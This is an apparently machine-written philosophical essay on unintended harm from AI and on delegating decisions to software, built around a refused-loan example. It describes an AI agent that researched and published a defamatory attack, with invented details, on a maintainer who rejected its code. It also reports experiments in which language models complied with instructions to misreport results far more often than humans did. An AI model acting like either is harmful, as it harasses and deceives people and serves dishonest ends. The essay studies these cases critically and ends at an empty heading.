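# Unintended harm from artificial intelligence and consent to automated authority

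## What do harm, intention, authority and consent mean when a machine decides?

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely settles, a decision about a person. Lenders use them to grant or refuse credit, employers to screen applicants, hospitals to allocate care, and courts to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Some systems use machine learning to derive their rules from past data, and others follow a few rules written by a person. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) thinks this difference often matters little, because many of the same ethical and political issues arise either way.

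AI systems raise two related questions. The first is whether they, and the people who build and use them, can cause harm that nobody intended, and who is then responsible for it. The second is how individuals and institutions come to delegate decisions to software, and whether they, or the people affected, choose this in any meaningful sense. Delegation means handing a decision to another agent or to a system. Most of the vocabulary for both questions comes from law and moral philosophy and is older than the software.

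### A refused loan

Ruth, a home-care nurse, applies for a £6,000 loan to replace the car she uses to visit patients. The lender runs scoring software that it bought from another company. The software uses Ruth's application and credit file to compute a 20% chance that she will default, largely because she changed jobs twice last year. The lender's rule is to refuse anyone above 15%, so Ruth receives a refusal within a minute. She would have repaid every instalment. Her old car soon fails, and she loses a third of her visits and the pay for them.

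We are assuming that Ruth would have repaid. In a real case nobody could check this, since a refused applicant leaves no repayment record. But the lender could refuse her even if its software worked properly. Suppose the estimates are statistically accurate, so that of every 100 applicants with a score of 20%, 20 would default and 80 would repay. If the lender earns £600 on a loan that goes well and loses £3,400 on one that goes badly, it breaks even at a default rate of 15% and expects to lose £200 on each applicant with Ruth's score (0.8 × 600 − 0.2 × 3,400 = −200). So it refuses all 100, including the 80 who, like Ruth, would have repaid.

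### Harming and wronging

Did the refusal harm her? The usual starting point is the counterfactual comparative account, which Carlson (2018) gives in a standard form: an event or action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Harm on this view is a gap between the life Ruth leads and the life she would otherwise have led. With W for how well her life goes,

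harm of refusing = max(0, W if approved − W if refused).

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a measure of this kind for the decisions of AI systems, with a floor at zero. When the measure is applied person by person, the floor stops one person's gain from cancelling another's loss. Some of the 20 who would have defaulted are better off without a debt they could not repay, and a plain average would let their gain offset Ruth's loss.

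How much the refusal harms Ruth depends largely on what it is compared with. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) recommends measuring harm against a specific default action or policy, rather than always against a world in which the agent does nothing. If the default is approval, Ruth loses a third of her visits because of the refusal. She loses nothing if the default is a lender without software, where a clerk with a checklist would have turned her down anyway. Philosophers call this the problem of pre-emption. In the example Unruh gives in *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (2022), Al breaks a man's nose, but someone else would have broken it if Al had not been there. On the counterfactual account the man suffers no harm, which Unruh finds implausible. The implication for lending is uncomfortable too, because if every lender in town runs similar software, each can point out that its own refusal made no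 difference.

Another worry is that a lender who refuses Ruth has merely failed to do her a favour. Unruh takes an example from the literature in which Batman means to give Robin some golf clubs, but tries them out and keeps them. Robin is worse off than he would have been, yet it seems odd to say he has suffered a harm. Unruh proposes that a person suffers harm if and only if her life contains ill-being (things that make it go badly) or her well-being is lower than it was before. On the afternoon of the refusal, then, Ruth has lost nothing she had. Once the visits stop, she is in a harmed state, but whether the lender put her there is a separate question, because Unruh distinguishes suffering harm from harming someone. The two accounts will often agree that someone in Ruth's position ends up harmed, but they differ over when, and over what that implies about the lender.

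LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) announces a paper that raises a more sweeping objection. Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, argues that in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true that the victim would have been better off nor true that he would not have been. If he is right, the conclusion about Ruth depends heavily on the stipulation about her repayments, which can't be assumed for real applicants. The comparative account nonetheless remains in common use. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) reports that most articles on algorithmic harm don't define it, and that the rest typically borrow a definition from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom a harm is a setback to an interest, something a person has a stake in. Ruth has a stake in her income, and the refusal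 sets it back when approval is the baseline.

Whether the lender wronged her is a separate question. As Diberardino and colleagues present Feinberg's view, one person wrongs another by treating them unjustly, in a morally indefensible way. Harm and wrong often coincide, but either can occur alone. In one of their examples, a company's software justifiably selects an employee for a layoff, which harms the employee without wronging them. In another, a company's algorithm rejects a job seeker because he belongs to a protected class, but a second company, which he prefers, hires him. The first company wronged him even though he suffered no setback.

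Ruth's loan could be a case of harm without a wrong or of a wrong without harm. If the 15% rule is a defensible way to run a lending business and the lender applied it evenly, Ruth may have been harmed without being wronged. If the software put her risk of default above 15% because her postcode stood in for her race, the lender wronged her, even if another lender had offered her the same terms that afternoon. The distinction matters for remedies because a person can be harmed without anyone owing her reparation.

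Harm can occur without malice. Diberardino and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Bradley, who holds that an account of harm should not presuppose vicious intent, since explosions and earthquakes harm people too. Feinberg held that bad luck or impersonal nature can defeat an interest, but only human beings can "invade" one, and the usual legal sense of harm requires an invasion. He added that people can invade interests negligently, so even this narrower sense does not require intent.

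### From purpose to accident

Criminal law has the most careful vocabulary for a person's mental attitude towards a harm. This section uses its terms only for comparison, since refusing a loan, for example, is not a crime. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many American states have adopted in part, has four grades of culpability, which Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks from most to least blameworthy. An accident for which nobody is to blame falls below all four.

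| Rung | State of mind | A version of Ruth's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | A manager with a grudge alters her file so that she fails |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | The lender knows that its rule turns away people who would repay, and keeps the rule |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Analysts warn that the software misreads frequent job changes, and the lender switches it on regardless |
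| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | Nobody tests how the software treats job changes, though any careful lender would |
| Accident | No risk that reasonable care would have revealed | A new clerical error in her credit file, which ordinary checks could not catch |

A harm that serves as a means to an end is intended at the highest level. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) cites an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, whatever his further purpose. So a lender that refused creditworthy applicants to steer them to a sister company's more expensive loans would intend the refusals, even if it had no wish to hurt the applicants. The probability of success doesn't matter at this level, so an assassin who hits his target with a very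 unlikely shot still intended to hit him.

Side effects are harder to classify. Ashton quotes the Law Commission's example of a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not aim to kill the passengers, but he knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. English law calls this oblique intent, and it can suffice for murder. In moral philosophy, and in the term "unintended harm", a harm usually counts as unintended if it was neither anyone's aim nor a means to that aim. Unintended harm therefore includes harm that people foresaw, even if they knew it was virtually certain.

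The lender in the original story is practically certain that most applicants with a 20% score would repay, but it doesn't know which ones. It may still count as knowing that it is harming Ruth. The *Model Penal Code* treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge of a fact, unless the person actually believes otherwise, and 80% might qualify. But a place near the top of the ladder does not by itself make the lender a wrongdoer. Recklessness and negligence require an unjustifiable risk, while the definition of knowledge has no such requirement. A dentist knows that an extraction will hurt, but that doesn't make it wrong to perform one. Whether the lender may knowingly turn away 80 good borrowers to avoid 20 bad ones depends on its reasons, which the ladder does not cover.

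For the same reason, a person can cause a harm without deserving blame for it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) separates four senses of the word "responsible". A person has causal responsibility for an outcome if she is a cause of it, and role-responsibility if her position comes with tasks or duties. She has legal liability if she is exposed to a legal sanction, and moral responsibility if the outcome is hers in a way that can warrant praise or blame. In the accident version of Ruth's case, the clerk who mistyped her file is perhaps only causally responsible for the refusal. *What's my role?* (2024) gives the common view that causal responsibility is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. Moral responsibility also depends partly on what the person knew or could have known, which *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) treats as a separate, epistemic condition.

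Someone can sometimes be responsible for a harm without having caused it. The law can hold an employer liable for an employee's act even if the employer contributed nothing to it, and some moral responsibility seems to follow from social expectations rather than from causation. Ordinary judgements of responsibility are even less strict. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI-assisted bail decisions, found that respondents assigned causal responsibility and blame to humans and AI systems to a similar degree, though they attributed authority and obligation more to the humans. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when blame seems called for but nobody meets the conditions for it.

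### Who decides, and by what right

The refusal of Ruth's loan application involves four parties. The developer is the company that built the scoring software and chose the data behind it. The deployer is the lender, which put the software to use and set the 15% rule. The operator is the loan officer who enters the application and reads the result. Ruth is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. One firm can fill several of these roles, as when a bank writes its own software, but each role still has its own duties.

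The operator's importance depends on whether the system advises or decides. The software advises if the officer sees the 20% on a screen beside Ruth's payslips and then makes up her mind, and it decides if the letter goes out without anybody reading the file. Many cases fall between these, because an officer may have the right to overrule the score but almost never do it. In those cases, a better test than the formal right is whether a different score would have changed the answer if everything else in the file had stayed the same.

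In either arrangement, somebody has power over Ruth. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) defines power as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests, and says that designers and vendors hold it, as well as the institution that signs the letter. Lazar measures power by how strongly it affects a person, how much of her life it reaches and how many people are subject to it. A lender's clerk in 1970 had power over the applicants at one branch, while a developer whose software serves forty lenders has a little power over a great many people, most of whom have never heard of the developer. Lazar holds that as long as people keep effective control of the software, it is a tool and the power is theirs.

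Authority is more than power. A hacker who deletes Ruth's application has power over her, but nobody treats the deletion as a decision. The lender's refusal has standing as a decision, so the branch acts on it, the file closes, and Ruth has to make other plans. A system has automated authority when its outputs have that standing, whether or not they should.

Legitimacy has two senses. In the normative sense, power is legitimate if it is morally permissible for someone to hold it over others. In the descriptive sense, which comes from the sociologist Max Weber, power is legitimate if people believe it is permissible. If nine out of ten customers called a lender's automated scoring fair in a survey, it would have descriptive legitimacy but might still lack normative legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt point to Enron and Volkswagen, which the public considered upstanding companies until their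 misconduct came out. They expect public belief to be an especially poor guide with automated systems, because the systems are often proprietary, look objective, and become harder to question as they become part of daily life.

They also separate legitimacy from performance. If you care about your friend and invest better than she does, you would make better choices with her money, but you still aren't entitled to make them. Similarly, greater accuracy makes a credit score better, but it doesn't explain why this company may decide who gets credit. (Lazar instead uses "proper authority" for the question of who may hold power and "procedural legitimacy" for how they use it.) Lenders can often answer that the law already permits them to set the terms of their loans, and Stone and Mittelstadt assume that such existing powers need no new justification. But if the developer's engineers chose what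 counts against an applicant, a party nobody authorised now shares in the decision, and its relation to the applicant does need a new justification.

Consent is the most familiar candidate. It can permit an act that would otherwise wrong the person who consents, as when a patient agrees to surgery that would otherwise be assault. But it does this only when it is valid, meaning that a competent person has given informed and voluntary agreement. It is open to doubt whether a ticked box on Ruth's application form could meet that standard.

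Suppose, finally, that everyone behind the refusal meant well. The developer wanted accurate scores, the lender wanted to spare people debts they couldn't repay, and the officer followed the rules because she thought them fair. Ruth still loses her visits. Their good intentions rule out malice and may clear them of blame, but they don't reduce the harm or show that these were the right people to decide. Lazar makes the second point more generally, arguing that noble ends can outweigh the objections to one person's power over another but cannot fully resolve them. Because harm doesn't require a bad intention, a lender needs more than good intentions to justify handing loan decisions to software. It has to show what harm the system will foreseeably do and what entitles anyone to impose that harm on people like Ruth.

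## Can an AI system be a source of harm if it intends nothing?

Philosophers have traditionally divided evils into two kinds. Moral evil comes from human agency and includes war and torture, while natural evil comes from earthquakes, floods and disease. Harm from software fits neither kind well, because people make software but may not want or expect what it does. Floridi and Sanders (2001), in *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, therefore proposed a third kind, artificial evil, meaning severe and unnecessary damage caused by an artificial agent. One of their examples is a computer-based monitor that reboots during surgery because its software clashes with another program, putting the patient at greater risk until the monitor restarts.

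### Artificial evil

Floridi and Sanders describe an action as a message from an agent, which initiates it, to a "patient", which is whoever or whatever the action affects. They define an action as evil if it severely and unnecessarily damages the patient's welfare, or could do so. An agent is evil only because enough of its actions or intentions are, and even this is hard to state precisely because nobody can list everything an agent might do. Whether an action was evil therefore depends on the harm it did or could have done to the patient, not on the agent's state of mind.

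Their definition of an agent is undemanding too. An agent is any system that initiates a change, produces an effect or exerts power in its environment. It is artificial if it depends on people for its existence, at least at first. It is autonomous if it has some control over its own states, senses and responds to its surroundings, and pursues its goals without other agents directly intervening. This gives four types:

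| | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | A person, an animal | A robot, an expert system, a computer virus |
| Not autonomous | A flood, an earthquake | Traffic, inflation, pollution |

Moral evil comes from natural, autonomous agents who are responsible for what they do. Natural evil comes from events such as floods, and also from people who aren't responsible, such as a healthy carrier who unknowingly spreads a disease. Artificial evil is any evil that comes from artificial agents. None of these definitions requires software to understand or want anything, so if we accept them, an AI system can be a source of evil. But this conclusion follows easily because the definition of an agent is so broad. It includes even traffic, so calling a program an agent tells us very little about it.

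Floridi and Sanders also defend a stronger thesis, that software can suffer evil as well as cause it. They rank states of cyberspace by "entropy", with higher entropy being worse. An action is evil if it would make at least one starting state worse, and good if it would make none worse. People have to supply the ranking, since deleting data might be the work of a virus or a useful clean-up. The test is so strict that a bug that corrupts one file in rare circumstances would make running the program evil, although they add that the same method can show some actions to be more evil than others. A reader can reject this account and still accept that software causes severe damage to people.

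### Parents, pets and manufacturers

One objection is that artificial evil is just indirect human evil. If a divine creator can be blamed for earthquakes, programmers can be blamed for their programs. Floridi and Sanders accept this for artificial agents that aren't autonomous, just as people are accountable for pollution because it depends directly on what they do. For autonomous agents, they prefer to compare programmers to parents. Parents may deserve part of the blame for what a child does, but the child's wrongs are not normally treated as theirs.

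They support the comparison with two sorts of program whose makers don't decide what the program will do on a given occasion. Some make random choices, and someone who gives you a coin is hardly responsible for what you decide by tossing it. Others adapt through experience. For the second sort, they cite Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and consider its programmers only indirectly responsible for its win.

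The comparison with parents works badly for a commercial product. One reason we stop blaming parents is that children grow up and can answer for themselves. Floridi and Sanders deny that artificial agents can be blamed. They compare them to pets, which can do damage but lack the intelligence, intentionality and freedom to be morally responsible for it. Yet we do blame pet owners. If a dog bites a postman, the owner who left the gate open is still to blame, even though the dog was acting autonomously.

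A manufacturer also has far more control than a parent. It chooses the training data, runs trials before release, sells copies and can withdraw the product. Suppose a developer tests an agent on 10,000 tasks and finds that it deletes an important file in three of them. The developer can't tell which customers will lose a file, but if customers run a million similar tasks, it should expect about 300 deletions. Ruth's lender was in much the same position with the applicants it refused.

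A developer can be to blame for careless testing without the program being to blame for anything, so the immediate cause of the damage can still be something that nobody can sensibly condemn. Some developers will have tested carefully and found no problem. A severe harm that follows may then be nobody's fault, although the law may still make somebody pay for it. Such cases seem possible, but a program's unpredictability isn't enough to show that a particular case is one of them.

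### Does evil need malice?

Floridi and Sanders develop their claim that evil can be unintentional in reply to the philosopher John Kekes, who holds that evil actions always reflect badly on the agents who perform them. This view is hard to apply to agents who didn't understand what they were doing. Kekes responds by holding some people responsible for evil actions that were not autonomous, so he gives up the principle that "ought implies can", which means that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Floridi and Sanders keep the principle and instead deny that every evil action has a responsible agent. Their example is Oedipus, who in the myth kills his father and marries his mother without knowing who they are.

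Keeping "ought implies can" seems the better choice, but it doesn't require us to call unintended damage evil. We could reserve that word for agents who know what they are doing and call the rest harm. Floridi and Sanders mention a similar definition, which requires an evil action to be conscious, voluntary and wilful, and reply that it captures only moral evil. Much of this dispute is about the word "evil". Philosophers of religion have long applied it to famines and plagues, so in their sense evil doesn't require malice. In ordinary speech the word condemns someone, and it would be absurd to condemn the rebooting monitor. "Severe unintended harm" describes what the monitor causes just as well, without implying malice.

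Aslantatar (2025), in *A new problem of evil?*, returns to the religious sense and presents artificial evil as a mixture of moral and natural evil. The suffering is real, but neither nature nor a human moral agent produces it directly. Aslantatar then asks whether AI autonomy might be justified in a way similar to the Free Will Defence, the argument that God may permit evil because a world with free creatures is good enough to justify it. The parallel looks weak because the Free Will Defence treats freedom as valuable in the creatures that have it, whereas a coding agent's autonomy is valuable mainly because it saves its user time, and it may harm somebody else. Whether that autonomy is justified therefore depends on weighing the user's convenience against the other person's loss.

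*Sinful AI* (Wilby, 2023) asks whether a machine could ever deserve to be called "evil" in the condemning sense. Wilby starts from P. F. Strawson's view that being morally responsible means being an appropriate target of "reactive attitudes" such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. We suspend these attitudes towards small children and people with severe delusions, and try to manage their behaviour instead. Sociopaths are a puzzle for this view because they also lack a normal capacity for moral relationships, yet their lack of sympathy makes us angrier, while we treat a child's immaturity as an excuse.

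Wilby argues that a person with little sympathy can have an excuse for minor failings but not for atrocities, because the two require different amounts of regard for others. It takes a lot of sympathy to help a very fragile person well, and hardly any to see that you shouldn't torture someone. He applies this to three kinds of AI. A mere tool is exempt from blame. A fully autonomous agent would take part in our moral practices much as we do. He thinks the danger lies with hybrid agents, which can work out how to achieve things but have only a weak capacity for empathy. They would be responsible enough to be capable of extreme evil, and their detachment would allow them to commit it.

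This depends heavily on the empathy being weak rather than absent. A system with no empathy counts only as a tool, however much damage it does, and Wilby offers no test for telling weak empathy from a fluent imitation of it. His remedy of fully integrating AI systems into our moral practices is also less reassuring than it sounds, since people who were well integrated into their communities have taken part in atrocities.

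### Could software be a moral agent?

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) uses an example in which Tommy destroys Marvin's house to show that our judgement depends on whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being. Semler then asks what follows if Tommy is an AI system. He distinguishes "deontic" moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, from "responsible" moral agents, for whom judgements about responsibility, such as blame, are also appropriate. In principle, something could be a deontic agent without being a responsible one, and so could do wrong without being blameworthy.

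Semler holds that AI systems could be moral agents in principle, and rejects the common argument that software can't be one because it isn't conscious. Existing systems fail for other reasons. Moral agency requires intentional action, which requires mental states, and Semler argues that large language models and reinforcement learning systems have none on either of two leading views. Interpretivists hold, roughly, that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. Representationalists look for internal states that stand for things in the world. Semler adds that an agent would need moral competence, and that current systems have at most a minimal level of it because they don't properly respond to moral reasons or understand them.

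If Semler is right, an AI system that destroys Marvin's house harms him without wronging him, and any wrong must have been done by a person, perhaps whoever put the system in charge of demolition. This is compatible with the idea of artificial evil, which requires much less of an agent. But the thesis dates from January 2025 and rests partly on evidence about the systems of the time, so its conclusion about "existing" AI should be checked against newer systems.

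### Intention as a pattern of behaviour

The law has long used a less demanding idea of intention. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed that he was joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct had reasonably led the buyer to believe he was serious. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay take such cases to show that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility rather than a description of someone's state of mind. Courts also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay therefore ask when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, rather than whether the system "really" has intentions.

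Two experiments are designed to test for functional intention in AI agents. One tests whether agents keep to an objective through a cascade of failures, and the other tests whether they come up with negotiation strategies that nobody programmed. Both concern the relation between means and ends. Suppose you ask an agent to book a meeting room and the booking website is down. If it emails the caretaker, gets no answer, and then tries the building next door, its behaviour is organised around getting a room. A script that reports an error and stops lacks this flexibility. There are many cases in between, so functional intention comes in degrees.

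Gervais and Nay deny that any of this amounts to consciousness, subjective experience or moral agency, and they would attribute the conduct to human principals. Their position is therefore compatible with Semler's. A court might treat an agent's offer as intentional to protect the person who relied on it, even if the agent has no mental states.

The functional view complicates "unintended harm". If a program's functional goals count as intentions, a harm that no person wanted could still be a means to the program's end. It is clearer to call a harm "unintended" when no person intended it, and to describe the software's goals separately. A case from early 2026 shows why both descriptions are needed.

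### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun. Matplotlib is a library for drawing graphs in the programming language Python, and it has about 130 million downloads a month. The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it to act on the internet. The rejection was routine, because Matplotlib requires a human who understands any new code to be involved in submitting it. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project had set this task aside for beginners, and that he had spent longer writing up the task than it would have taken him to make the change.

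The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. According to the opening of Shambaugh's first account, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent went through his past contributions to make him look like a hypocrite, speculated that he was insecure and afraid of competition, searched for personal information about him, and presented invented details as fact. It also left a link to the post under the rejected change, with a comment that Willison (2026) quotes: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

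The post persuaded some people. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations from him that AI had made up. The site later apologised.

The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". According to the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and mostly sent it replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. The agent's personality came from a "soul" document in plain English, which described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an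 asshole. The document contained none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down first appeared.

Nobody can verify this story, and outsiders have no logs beyond the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI. His best evidence for autonomy is the activity record. He says the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. The research and writing also happened too quickly for a person to have done them by hand. But the record can't rule out a single message from the operator in the seventh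 hour.

Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people suppose whether a person was behind the attack. Either somebody has a cheap and untraceable tool for harassment, or software chose to attack a person who stood in its way, and both are bad news. This seems right about the danger, which isn't limited to blog posts. A bioethicist points out in Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* that agents can also make phone calls, file work orders and create cryptocurrency wallets. But the answer matters a good deal for whether anyone intended the harm. Shambaugh puts the chance that a person did at one in four, in which case this was ordinary malice carried out with a new tool.

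If the more likely story is true, the agent counts as autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense, because it monitored replies to its work, responded to them and pursued its task without direct intervention. It is less clear that the damage was severe. Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a reply and believes he has contained the damage for now, though he doubts that the next thousand targets will be as well prepared. But the definition includes actions that *could* do severe damage, so the attack would probably qualify as artificial evil.

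The attack also looks like a means to an end. The rejection blocked the agent's change, publicly shaming the maintainer might have reversed it, and the agent put the link where the maintainers would see it. But the language model may instead have been continuing a familiar script in which a rejected contributor writes an angry post. Researchers could test this by running the same agent many times and varying whether an attack could help get its code accepted. If the agent were pursuing acceptance, it should attack less often when attacking was useless. Such a test would be hard to set up without the original logs, especially as the operator kept switching between models from different companies. Functional intention is a plausible explanation for the attack, but the evidence doesn't establish it.

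The agent later published an apology, while the attack stayed online. The bioethicist in Truthdig argues that an agent can simulate regret but can't truly bear a sanction, repair the damage or ask forgiveness, and that granting such agents personhood would invite "responsibility laundering", in which people blame the bot. The apology fits this description of simulated regret well. It also suggests that an AI system can take part in the outward forms of moral life, which Wilby hopes will make such systems safer, without putting anything right.

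The absence of malice does not clear the operator either. *No One to Blame* (2026) finds 17 of its 20 conditions for AI unaccountability in the OpenClaw case, and says that the sequence from code submission to published attack was too fast for a human to intervene. That may be true of the publication, but the operator had told the agent to respond without asking. The operator then left the agent running for six more days, and could have taken the post down on any of them.

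## How do people do harm through AI without meaning to?

The operator of MJ Rathbun may never have wanted an attack on Scott Shambaugh. People who do harm through software often don't intend it, but how much blame they deserve depends on why they failed to foresee or prevent it.

### Not knowing and not checking

People usually aren't to blame for harm they cause through ignorance. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle isn't to blame for poisoning the patient. But philosophers call ignorance culpable when it is the person's own fault. In a 1983 paper, Holly Smith describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He doesn't know that the dose is dangerous, but he would have known if he had read his medical journals. He is blameless for his ignorance only if he was blameless for not reading them.

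Companies that deploy software can usually check it earlier, such as in a trial before they buy it. If Ruth's lender never tested how its software treats job changes, it can't excuse refusing her by saying that it didn't know. If an ordinary test would have found nothing, the lender was still careless, but its carelessness doesn't explain the refusal.

Sometimes people don't realise that they ought to check. The philosopher Gideon Rosen argues that this makes blame very hard to establish. If the manager who skipped the test didn't know that such software needs testing, we have to ask whether he was to blame for his ignorance, and keep tracing back until we find somebody who knowingly did what he believed was wrong. We can rarely be confident of finding such a person, so Rosen concludes that we can rarely be confident in blaming anyone. This is hard to accept about a driver who reverses over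 a cyclist because it never crossed his mind to look. One reply is that the driver cared too little about other people to wonder whether anybody was behind him, and that this is a fault even if he was unaware of it.

### Thoughtlessness

Hannah Arendt gave the best-known description of a related fault, which she called thoughtlessness. In 1961 she attended the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps. Her book *Eichmann in Jerusalem* portrays a man who spoke in stock phrases, cared about his career and seemed unable to see anything from another person's point of view. She distinguished thoughtlessness from stupidity. It also differs from ignorance, because Eichmann knew that the people he deported were being sent to death camps.

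Eichmann may have been a poor example of thoughtlessness. The historian Bettina Stangneth studied his notes and recorded conversations from 1950s Argentina, where he lived among sympathisers. She found a proud and committed antisemite who regretted that the killing had not gone further. If she is right, his dull manner at the trial was at least partly an act, and Arendt believed too much of it. Arendt's defenders answer that a fanatic can be thoughtless too, because he can repeat his ideology's stock phrases instead of thinking. This defends her concept of thoughtlessness better than her portrait of Eichmann, since she had written that he was no fanatical antisemite.

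The concept is still useful for much smaller wrongs. An official who approves a change to a scoring rule may know every relevant fact and never picture the person who will receive the decision. Software makes this easier because it can decide thousands of cases without an official reading any of them.

### Asking for a result without asking how

Some people also benefit from not looking too closely. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether delegating to a machine makes people more willing to cheat. The researchers ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

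Participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each one, earning one US cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Everybody saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. In the first study, with 597 participants, some people reported the rolls themselves, while others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways. The second study, with 801 participants, was the same except that people in the delegation groups could choose to report the rolls themselves.

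| Method of reporting | What counted as honest | Share who were honest | 95% interval, compulsory delegation | 95% interval, optional delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reporting every roll correctly | About 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Writing a rule for each number | Rules that reported each roll as it fell | About 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Choosing data to train the program | The data set with accurate reports | About 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
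| Setting a goal on a dial | The setting "maximize accuracy" | About 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

The figure for the dial should be read with caution, because one of its seven settings counted as honest and people who turned it at random would have been "honest" about 14% of the time. But the Max Planck Institute reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent. That is at least 28% of everyone who used the dial, whereas random turning would have landed on "maximize profit" only 14% of the time. Köbis and colleagues also repeated their analysis with the numbers reported for the rolls instead of these categories, and their main findings held.

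The effect was similar whether delegation was compulsory or voluntary. About half of those who had the choice delegated, whichever kind of instruction they would have to give, although the researchers had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people. So participants don't seem to have chosen the dial as cover for cheating, but many used it that way once they had it. The compulsory version gives more reliable evidence, because people who volunteer to delegate may differ from those who don't.

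A participant who turns the dial to "maximize profit" never asks for a false report, but in this task I think she usually intends one. The rolls are fixed, so anyone who thinks about it for a moment will see that the program can earn more only by lying.

Outside the laboratory the answer is often less clear, because most goals can be reached honestly. Köbis and colleagues mention rental software that was marketed as pursuing "every possible opportunity to increase price" and that allegedly fixed prices unlawfully. A landlord who used it may have thought it would rely on better advertising or well-timed increases. People intend their ends and the means they choose, but this landlord left the choice of means to the software, so there may be no fact about whether he intended the price-fixing. He was at least reckless if he suspected something of the kind and preferred not to ask, and at most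 negligent if it never occurred to him.

People can be just as vague when they instruct a machine in ordinary language. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for the die-roll task, both for a human agent and for a chatbot. They did not request cheating significantly more often from the chatbot than from the human. The researchers then recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them for complying. When the instructions asked for full cheating, 42% of the human agents complied, compared with 93% for the language model GPT-4. The gap remained when the researchers secretly gave people the instructions written for machines and gave machines those written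 for people. In a further experiment, participants could under-report income subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. When asked to declare nothing, 26% of human agents and 61% of machine agents complied.

A person who delegates a dubious task to a colleague therefore faces a check that a machine may not provide. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in the experiments (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so the machine figures may no longer apply. Even with those older models, a warning could help. The most effective one, placed at the end of the user's message, told the model that it was not permitted to misreport the rolls. The results for the dial don't depend on a language model, although nobody could gain more than 25 cents by cheating.

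### Agency laundering

A vague instruction may protect a person's good opinion of himself, and software can also protect him from other people's questions. In 2019 the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham called the second practice agency laundering. A person launders his agency when he uses a technology or process to act for him in a way that obscures his own moral responsibility and keeps others from demanding an account of the bad results. Their cases include the software Uber uses to manage its drivers, automated evaluation of schoolteachers and risk scores in criminal sentencing.

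Suppose Ruth rings the lender and an employee tells her that "the system declined you". This is true, but the lender chose the system and set the 15% rule. There is no responsibility gap here, because somebody meets the conditions for responsibility, although the software makes it hard to see who. Laundering needn't be deliberate. A manager who sincerely thinks the score is objective may give Ruth the same answer, and she still won't be able to find out who decided what. But not every use of complicated software is laundering. If the employee explained the 15% rule and named the manager who set it, the lender would be using the same software without concealing who was responsible.

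### Many hands and unjust structures

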